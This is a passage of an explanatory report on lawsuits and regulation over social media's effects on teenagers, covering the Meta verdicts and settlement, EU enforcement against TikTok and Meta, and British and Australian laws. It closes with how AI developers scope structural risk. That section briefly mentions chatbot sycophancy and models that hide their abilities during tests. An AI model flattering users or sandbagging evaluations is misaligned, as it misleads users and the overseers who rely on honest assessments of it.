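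Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. That percentage is Meta's portion of the blame it shared with YouTube. It does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's depression, and the jury did not estimate how much of her depression came from her family.

In June, Kuhl also denied the companies a new trial. Her ruling, as quoted by the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, called the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. A judge can find the evidence sufficient without agreeing with the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). An appeals court could still decide that Section 230 covers these features, which would weaken thousands of other cases.

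### New Mexico's case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under consumer-protection law. Such a claim concerns what a company told the public about its product, so a state can win without showing how much of any child's distress came from Instagram. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury deliberated for one day and found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms for young users. It set civil penalties of $375 million.

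In a second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of testimony on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community, such as polluting a river. In August he ruled that it had and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, of which $420 million would go to treatment for young people. That brought the total to $942 million, according to The Korea Times' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 mil. to address kids' mental health* (2026), or less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta said it would appeal. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October was in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech.

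Biedscheid, the judge, compared Meta to a factory, writing that its harms spread beyond its platforms to the rest of the internet and the real world. This sounds like structural risk, since a town's dirty air usually comes from many factories. But a court can still order one factory to clean its smoke, and the air will get somewhat cleaner even while the others keep polluting. Biedscheid similarly issued a five-year decree ordering monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on contact between adults and minors, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

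He stopped short of ordering full age verification. Federal children's privacy law prevented him from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13, and he thought it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to impose full verification on Meta alone. He therefore accepted a version of the argument that one company cannot act alone, but as a matter of fairness to Meta, without finding that the checks would be useless.

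### The settlement with the states

The largest case, against Meta, went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued together in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. The states' investigation had followed the Journal's reports on Instagram, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*. In the second week, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it. Meta settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, as WVIA's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports.

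News reports put the total for Meta's settlements at either $17 billion or $18 billion because there were two agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main one, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for a little over $1 billion. Together, the agreements total about $18 billion and include 52 attorneys general. The other two states are New Mexico, which had its own judgment, and Florida, whose attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and promised to go to trial. Spread over ten years, $18 billion is about 3% of Meta's 2025 profit each year.

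For users under 18, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) list these main changes:

- a limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined
- a block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
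- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and on extreme makeup filters
- the option of a feed that Meta's recommendation systems do not personalize, and of turning autoplay off
- stronger methods of estimating users' ages
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
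- an independent auditor

Some of these measures are weaker than the announcements suggested. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the time limit a "hard cap", but parents can lift both the limit and the night block. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the school-hours rule. Infinite scroll, one of the main features at issue in Los Angeles, remains. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that omission in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

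The non-personalized feed is the most similar to the ranking changes that Facebook's researchers had tested, but it is off unless a teenager or parent turns it on. Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices* (2026) points out that the same is true of the autoplay control. Meta will remind teenagers that the non-personalized feed exists, but if they respond as they did to "Take a Break", few will choose it. The night block is on by default, so it will affect nearly everyone whose parents leave it on.

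The auditor may matter more than any single rule. For years outsiders could not check Meta's claims about its products, but the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the data. Meta has also agreed to set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

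Nobody has measured how the changes affect teenagers' sleep or mood, so none of them yet counts as a design lever in the strict sense. Many of the provisions don't take effect until 2027. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta director who testified for the states, wanted the settlement to require Meta to achieve results as well as introduce features.

### Waiting for TikTok and YouTube

Meta appealed to its competitors when it announced the settlement. "We cannot do it alone," the company wrote, arguing that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. The agreement reflects this claim by tightening Meta's terms if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable ones. Meta's daily limit would then fall to one hour on each platform, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both rules would last ten years instead of five.

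Meta says that about $12.7 billion of the money is firm and that it will release the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments to the states.

Meta has reason to accept paying $5.3 billion more if its rivals join. It loses most if it is the only company that sends teenagers away after two hours, and in that case it keeps the money, which offsets some of the loss. If the others join, Meta pays but is no longer at a disadvantage. The payment also gives the states more reason to press TikTok and YouTube, which benefits Meta. Neither company answered when Fortune (2026) asked whether it would join, and the states' separate cases against them were still unresolved in late 2026.

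Researchers have since estimated how much the settlement's effect depends on Meta's rivals. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) describes a November 2026 letter to the medical journal JAMA in which Dimitri Christakis, Lauren Hale and a colleague applied the settlement's rules to old records of teenagers' phone use. Facebook and Instagram made up only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on five big platforms. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of them, compared with 63.1% if the limit had applied across all five platforms.

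| | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers whom the two-hour limit would affect | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented per teenager on days over the limit | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the night block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on those nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

The data came from 1,803 Android users between November 2020 and August 2025. The estimates cover how many teenagers the rules would reach, not what happens to them afterward. The researchers acknowledge in Segye Ilbo's *청소년 SNS 이용 제한, 5개 플랫폼으로 확대해야* that tracking only phones misses time on tablets and computers. That omission probably matters most for YouTube. naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*, a Polish report on the letter, adds that Christakis and Hale serve as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

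The 63.1% figure also seems to be based on a single two-hour limit for all five apps together, which is stricter than anything in the settlement. With an hour allowed on each platform, a teenager who moved from one to the next could still spend four or five hours a day.

Meta's claim that restricted teenagers "simply move" goes further than this evidence, because the researchers measured where teenagers already spend their time and did not observe anyone reaching a limit. If a girl would lose 58 minutes of Instagram on a heavy day but spends half of that time on TikTok instead, she still gets 29 minutes back. The rule achieves nothing only if she moves all of it, and only then is the harm structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's strict sense. Some movement is very likely, and it may be considerable at two in the morning, with every other app still open. But Meta will keep the two-hour limit for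 five years whether or not anyone follows, which implies that acting alone has some value.

Once the rules take effect in the participating states, researchers could measure how much they change teenagers' use. If Meta doesn't extend the rules to Florida, researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in neighboring Georgia. The comparison would help quantify an argument that executives have made for a decade without figures.

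### Cases that ended before a verdict

The settlement did not establish whether the states' allegations were true. Meta denied them and admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement expressly sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Individuals, schools and school districts can still sue.

Most of the young plaintiffs in the next test cases also settled. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C. before a trial planned for August, and R.K.C. then dropped the claims against Meta. In the autumn, all four companies settled with two more plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B. Meta's last settlement came two days after jury selection began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap's came on 2 November, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media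 trial days after Meta* (2026).

Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, repeats figures that Bloomberg got from anonymous sources and reports about 9,800 pending personal injury cases. Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. That may be true, since a company can pay to avoid the cost of a trial without expecting to lose. The plaintiffs may also have preferred a guaranteed payment to the risk of a divided jury.

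But settling the autumn case deprived the public of testimony from Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, who had all been due to appear, and kept internal documents out of court. Courts hold bellwether trials so that both sides can learn how strong the remaining claims are. Of the Los Angeles test cases so far, only Kaley's has produced a verdict, and a divided jury's decision about one young woman is weak evidence about the other 9,800 cases.

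### The scientific dispute

Even many verdicts would not settle whether social media explains the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers as a group. At the Los Angeles trial, the companies insisted that there was no scientific proof that social media causes any mental health problems.

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, is among the researchers who see serious harm. He told NPR's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) that about half of young people report at least one symptom of clinical dependency on social media, and that those who struggle to stop also report more depression, loneliness and anxiety. But one symptom is weak evidence of dependency, and depression could be either a cause or an effect of struggling to stop.

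A researcher of digital media and marketing, writing in Reporter.gr's *Μπορούν οι απαγορεύσεις των μέσων κοινωνικής δικτύωσης να προστατεύσουν την ψυχική υγεία*, doubts that banning young people from social media would improve their mental health much. He names other reasons for the rise in reported problems, including better detection and the isolation of the pandemic. He adds that bans would make it harder for teenagers who feel cut off where they live to find people like themselves online. Better detection could explain more diagnoses without any change in how teenagers feel, but it explains increases in self-harm or suicide less convincingly, because changes in diagnosis matter less there.

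The evidence is better on the narrower question of sleep. Hale says there is overwhelming agreement that smartphone and social media use harms sleep, mainly by delaying it. In a paper from October 2026, she, Christakis and a colleague compared the same young people across different nights. On nights when they used their phones more than usual, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept more than 20 minutes less. This comparison rules out explanations such as family income or a long-standing illness, which don't change from one night to the next. But someone who can't sleep may pick up the phone, and an argument with a friend could cause both the scrolling and the bad night.

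People can decide that Instagram should stop sending alerts to 14-year-olds at one in the morning without knowing how much of a generation's depression it caused. If the link with sleep is at least partly causal, the night block is the rule in the settlement most likely to do measurable good. The researchers found that teenagers used the apps almost as much between 10 p.m. and midnight as between midnight and 6 a.m., so the longer block, which depends on Meta's rivals, could remove nearly twice as much late use as the shorter one.

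### Objections to the settlement

Critics attack the agreement from opposite sides. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies too much on parental controls and doesn't change the default algorithms that keep children on the apps. Relying on parental controls resembles the old argument that users choose what they see, except that parents now make the choices. Jain's criticism has some force, because a teenager whose parents are absent or overworked gets only the defaults. But the agreement's defaults are strict, which is a change from the optional tools Clegg offered in 2021.

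The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), which campaigns for civil liberties online, thinks the agreement goes too far. Meta has to estimate everyone's age to identify the teenagers, so adults will also go through a process that EFF says threatens their rights. EFF also objects that teenagers can loosen most of the restrictions only through their parents, who then learn a great deal about their children's online lives. That could harm a gay teenager in a hostile home, for example. Finally, EFF fears that the agreement lets attorneys general enforce Meta's restrictions on content, which would give elected politicians a say in what young people may read. A narrower agreement that only limited teenagers' time could have avoided this last worry, because a time limit treats every post alike.

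Some of the settlement's critics also say that the government could never have imposed certain changes by law, because a court would have struck them down under the First Amendment. The American Enterprise Institute lists this complaint and another, that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has helped to write rules that will bind its competitors. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, sees the legal obstacle more favorably and told NPR that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. Meta could agree to changes that a legislature might have been unable to impose, but it did so only because it faced a trial. TikTok and YouTube have not yet agreed to similar changes.

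## What have regulators made platforms change?

The European Union has tried to achieve by law some of what the American states got from Meta in a settlement. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online services to look for and reduce society-wide harms connected with their products. To enforce these duties, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has to show that a company did too little to assess or reduce a risk. It doesn't have to prove that a platform harmed a particular person, or work out what share of teenage depression or political hostility the platform caused.

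### The duty to assess and reduce risks

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Peers (2026), a legal scholar, names Meta, X, Google and TikTok among the companies that run them. By September 2024 the Commission had put 25 services in this group, according to Cullen International (2024), a firm that tracks regulation.

Under Article 34 of the Act, each company must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, as well as negative effects on the protection of minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider whether the design of its recommender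 system, the software that chooses and orders posts, influences any of these risks. Article 34 doesn't mention polarization, but hostility between voters fits easily under "civic discourse". The word "foreseeable" also weakens the defense that the research is mixed, because a company must assess a plausible harm before anyone has proved it.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its examples include "adapting the design, features or functioning of their services" (quoted in AlgorithmWatch, 2023) and testing and adapting recommender systems. The Act therefore comes close to ordering companies to find and make design changes that reduce the risks, unless the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit.

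An independent auditor checks each company's work every year, and the company publishes the results. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings. Preliminary findings are accusations, and the company can read the evidence and reply. The Commission can end the case by accepting binding commitments from the company, or it can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

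### How the companies rated themselves

Nineteen services published their first systemic risk assessments and audits in late 2024. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) welcomes them as the first time major platforms had reported on how they might contribute to these risks. But the companies assess themselves, and as AlgorithmWatch had pointed out, the Act is "remarkably quiet" about how they should do it.

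*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok concedes that its recommendations may narrow what users see, and that watching many videos on one theme may harm them even if every video follows the rules. It calls this "Concentrated Content". But it gives this problem and several others, including extended use and social comparison, a single set of ratings, so readers can't tell how risky it thinks repeated recommendations are. For the whole group, it rates the probability of harm "Likely", and the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

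TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means the system avoids showing a series of similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. To support the "Medium" rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removals aren't evidence that it works. To test that, TikTok would need to count how often someone who watches one video about loneliness is still shown four more.

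The same mechanism could give a user a long run of videos attacking the other party, but the harms TikTok lists under this heading concern users' own well-being and safety, not how they feel about their opponents. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) argue that the platforms' assessments overlook the real threats to democracy. They work for two European advocacy groups, Liberties and EPD. The groups' *From First to Second Iteration* compares the second round of reports, from November 2025, with the first and finds no "substantive evolution" in how the companies treat risks to civic discourse and elections. Both groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but TikTok's report is public, so anyone can check Isola's reading of it.

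A company that looks mainly for disinformation will miss posts that are accurate but hostile to the other party's voters.

In its first official report on the dangers of online platforms, the Commission found "massive risks" but considered the companies' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The report relied on data from the platforms, which may explain the favorable assessment. The Commission's own investigations have since led it to much harsher conclusions about TikTok and Meta.

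### The enforcement record

These are the main steps the Commission has taken against TikTok, X and Meta:

| Date | Company | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for watching videos | Binding commitment to withdraw the feature |
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Transparency of advertising | Binding commitments |
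| December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | Decision and fine of €120 million |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| April 2026 | Meta | Keeping out children under 13 | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the feed | Preliminary finding |

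TikTok made the clearest binding change to a product in August 2024. TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, had given users in France and Spain points, exchangeable for vouchers, for activities such as watching and liking videos. The Commission worried that this would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok withdrew the program and promised never to bring it back in the EU. The company lost little, because the program was only a few months old and the main app didn't depend on it.

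The Commission fined X in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. It objected that anyone could buy a blue checkmark, which users might mistake for proof of identity. It also objected to X's advertising records and to the obstacles X created for researchers. None of these objections concerned which posts X's feed promotes.

The cases on addictive design go much further. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission said that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations keep people scrolling on "autopilot". It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that the app's time limits were too easy to dismiss.

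The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes nearly the same case against Meta. It adds that parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to learn them. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". These demands go further than the American states' settlement, which leaves infinite scroll alone. But Meta has accepted that settlement, while it can still contest the Commission's findings.

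TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on a constitutional law forum, calls the legal basis of the findings against Meta "contestable" and says they make more sense as strategy and symbolism. A preliminary finding can press a company to change its product before any court has considered whether the law requires it. That may be unfair to the company, but it may also be the only pressure available while the cases last. The Commission issued its findings against Meta almost 26 months after opening the investigation. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report that draws on Politico, points out that the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking the rules five times without fining it.

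### The case against TikTok's ranking

On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to ranking, accusing TikTok of showing people more videos about sadness, isolation or body image in the "For You" feed the more of them they watch. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before, and they knew of no such case elsewhere. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", to show that the harm came from repetition. They were not asking TikTok to remove anything.

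The Commission is asking TikTok for unusually specific changes. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, it wants TikTok to rely more on the preferences users explicitly state, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find and regularly test the algorithm. Dropping viewing time would mean setting its weight in the formula for engagement-based ranking to zero.

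The weight a recommendation system gives to viewing time can change which video it ranks first, as an invented example shows. The system predicts a 60% chance that a girl will watch a dieting video to the end and a 20% chance that she will tap "not interested". For a football video, the chances are 30% and 2%. If watching to the end counts as plus one and "not interested" as minus one, the dieting video scores 0.40 and the football video 0.28, so the dieting video ranks first. If watching to the end counts as zero, the scores are −0.20 and −0.02, and the football video ranks first. The Commission says that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something, which would widen the dieting video's lead in the first case.

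YouTube adopted watch time to reduce clickbait, so a TikTok feed that ignored viewing time could reward some new kind of bait. It would also lose a signal that often reflects real interest. TikTok could test the change on a random group of users before launching it, which is presumably why the Commission asks for regular testing.

TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission replies that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Its investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't yet check the claim. Such tests are also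 better at showing what the feed recommends than how much it harms viewers.

TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission on that second point. Martin reports that, according to an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old who later killed himself. Such tests are routine, but withholding a safeguard is hard to defend once there is good reason to think it protects children. The comparison could also show how much the safeguard helped, and the Commission has the power to demand the results.

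In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The proposal would also bar children under 13 from having their own accounts and let those aged 13 and 14 use only limited accounts that their parents manage, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

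### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses on types of content. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. Since July 2025, codes from the regulator, Ofcom, have called on services with risky recommender systems to filter such material out of children's feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

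The British rules change ranking, but only for listed kinds of harmful content. A stream of "what I eat in a day" videos might fall outside them and still concern the European Commission. Downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply in Britain when the age checks began. Some people were evidently avoiding the checks, though many of them may have been adults who didn't want to prove their age to a pornography site.

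Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents can't be fined. The law limits access but doesn't require any platform to change its feed. Children under 16 can still watch YouTube without an account, and when they turn 16 they can open one and get autoplay and personalized recommendations.

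The Australian law applies to the main platforms at once, so no company loses teenagers to a direct rival by obeying it. This addresses much of Meta's complaint that it can't act alone. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The companies had long described finding underage users as very difficult, but this shows they could find a great many when the law required it. The figure doesn't show how many children stopped using the apps, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones, and it doesn't measure their sleep or mood. Other governments have acted without waiting for such evidence. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that Britain has also introduced a ban for under-16s, and Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*,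 names Spain, France and Turkey among the countries that have adopted or plan similar limits.

### No equivalent for polarization

Regulators have tied compulsive use to infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and worsening sadness or body image to repeated recommendations, but they have not tied polarization to any particular feature. None of the Commission's findings in the table accuses a company of making people more hostile to their political opponents. The closest cases concern elections. In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania annulled its presidential election, but it was investigating coordinated manipulation and political advertising, not hostility between voters. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* looks at recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and finds a "sobering picture" of what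 the Act has done for civic discourse.

One binding rule in the EU's Digital Services Act applies to political posts. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. But only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, an EU official told Politico. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts far down the feed made users about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Even if switching feeds had the same effect on that 0.2%, the average across all TikTok users would change by 0.004 points. The experiments that turned the algorithm off found no measurable warming.

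When a reporter asked how rabbit holes might contribute to radicalization, a Commission official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. That is a reasonable way to choose a first case, since the experiments on polarization found small average effects and a company facing a large fine would cite the null results in its defense.

The other reason is political. A regulator who orders a platform to show fewer attacks on the other party has to decide what counts as an attack, and many attacks are aimed at the government. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case that covered Meta's decision to recommend less political content on Facebook and Instagram. That policy might have reduced partisan hostility, but one of the Commission's concerns was that it could harm civic discourse. Before the Online Safety Act passed, Britain's government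 dropped its plan for duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that the plan would lead to censorship.

Removing viewing time from a ranking formula doesn't require anyone to judge what a post says. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, the change could also apply to adults, whose feeds include political videos ranked by the same formula. Hostility might then fall, or it might rise if the remaining signals favor angry comments, as Facebook's did after 2018. The KIDS Act would not provide the same test of the effect on hostility, because its rule on engagement signals covers only children, most of whom can't vote.

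## What do AI developers say about structural risk?

EU law specifies which society-wide harms TikTok and Meta have to look for, but AI developers have mostly chosen for themselves which dangers their safety work covers. Several have published their reasons.

A developer can respond to structural risk in four ways. It can deny that the risk exists. It can admit the risk but leave it outside the scope of a particular policy or research program. It can call for collective action by governments or by all developers together. Or it can accept a duty by promising to act even if nobody else does. One document often combines several of these, so it helps to ask what the company would still have to do if every government and competitor did nothing.

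### Google DeepMind's reasons

In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues identify four areas of risk but address only misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe ones unlikely. They set structural risks aside because they consider these "a much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach. They also write that structural risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address", because dealing with them often takes new norms or institutions. They add that a single technical solution is unlikely, and that people may need a broad political debate just to agree on what would count as a solution.

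These reasons fit some of Shah and colleagues' examples better than others. No AI lab can settle how a country shares the income from automated work. But they also list AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships, and a future in which everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions. A developer chooses how strongly its companion encourages a lonely user to keep talking, and how its assistant answers moral questions. It can test a different design on some of its users without waiting for a new institution, though the test may show that the design hardly matters. If each risk needs its own approach, that is a good reason not to cover them all in one paper, but it does little to justify ignoring any particular one.

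Shah and colleagues also say structural risks cause damage slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. But they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research itself, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Governments would then have to build the new institutions in the same short period. Having time hasn't always helped, either. Facebook took more than four years after Monica Lee's finding about extremist groups to permanently ban recommendations of political groups.

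Shah and colleagues concede that much of the technical work will also be relevant to structural risks. For example, better methods of training a model toward any chosen target would let governments regulate models with loosely worded rules. If a parliament required chatbots not to foster dependence, a company would need a way to train a model to meet that vague standard. But these methods only help once somebody has written the rule.

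Some harms that critics compare with the effects of social media feeds do fall within the paper's scope. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, as misalignment. They suggest it may arise because human raters gave higher scores in training to answers that matched their own views. They count political persuasion by malicious users as misuse, and warn that it could destabilize democracies. Whether a developer's safety researchers work on a harm can therefore depend on how the developer classifies it.

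Dragan and colleagues mention structural risks only once in their blog post for general readers, in the list of four risk areas. They call a coordinated international approach to governance "critical" and add that other teams at the company work on harmful content, bias and transparency. Together, the paper and the post limit the scope of the safety research and call for collective action on the risks outside it.

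### OpenAI drops persuasion

Less than two weeks after Google DeepMind published that post, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, the autonomy of its models, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In principle, OpenAI could therefore have withheld a model for its persuasion risk alone. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among its categories.

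Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect in April, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that can improve itself. It also lists five areas for further research, including nuclear weapons and models that hide their abilities during tests. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI explains that persuasion does not meet its criteria and that many of the challenges around it "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the update as a whole as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

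The criteria exclude most slow, widespread harms. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The outcome must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Polarization would almost never qualify. A two-point change in warmth toward the other party, like the one Piccardi and colleagues measured, has no death toll or agreed economic cost, however many people it affects, and it may be reversible. The measurability requirement is a weaker reason to leave persuasion out, since Shah and colleagues cite tests of models' persuasiveness from 2024.

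OpenAI has a reasonable case for a high bar. A policy that can stop a release would lose its force if it covered every harm. It is also hard to set a limit on persuasiveness, because a model that talks people into taking their medicine is persuasive too. Fortune reports that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, voiced concerns.

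OpenAI gave up a test before release that could hold a model back, but it kept some duties related to persuasion. It forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It supported state bills in Florida and California on labeling the origin of AI-generated content, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that works on the same problem.

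Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards, even against the dangers it tracks, if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

These conditions are stricter than following the market, but they could still let standards slide. Suppose, with invented scores, that three companies have safeguards worth 9 out of 10 and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. If the other three have a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that its own change adds little danger because the least safe model is already available. Each might be right about its own change,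 but the public would still face three models with weaker safeguards than before. This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and only the condition about overall risk guards against it.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

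In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", a textbook case of structural risk. It argues that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so a company that paused while others carried on could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the more careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

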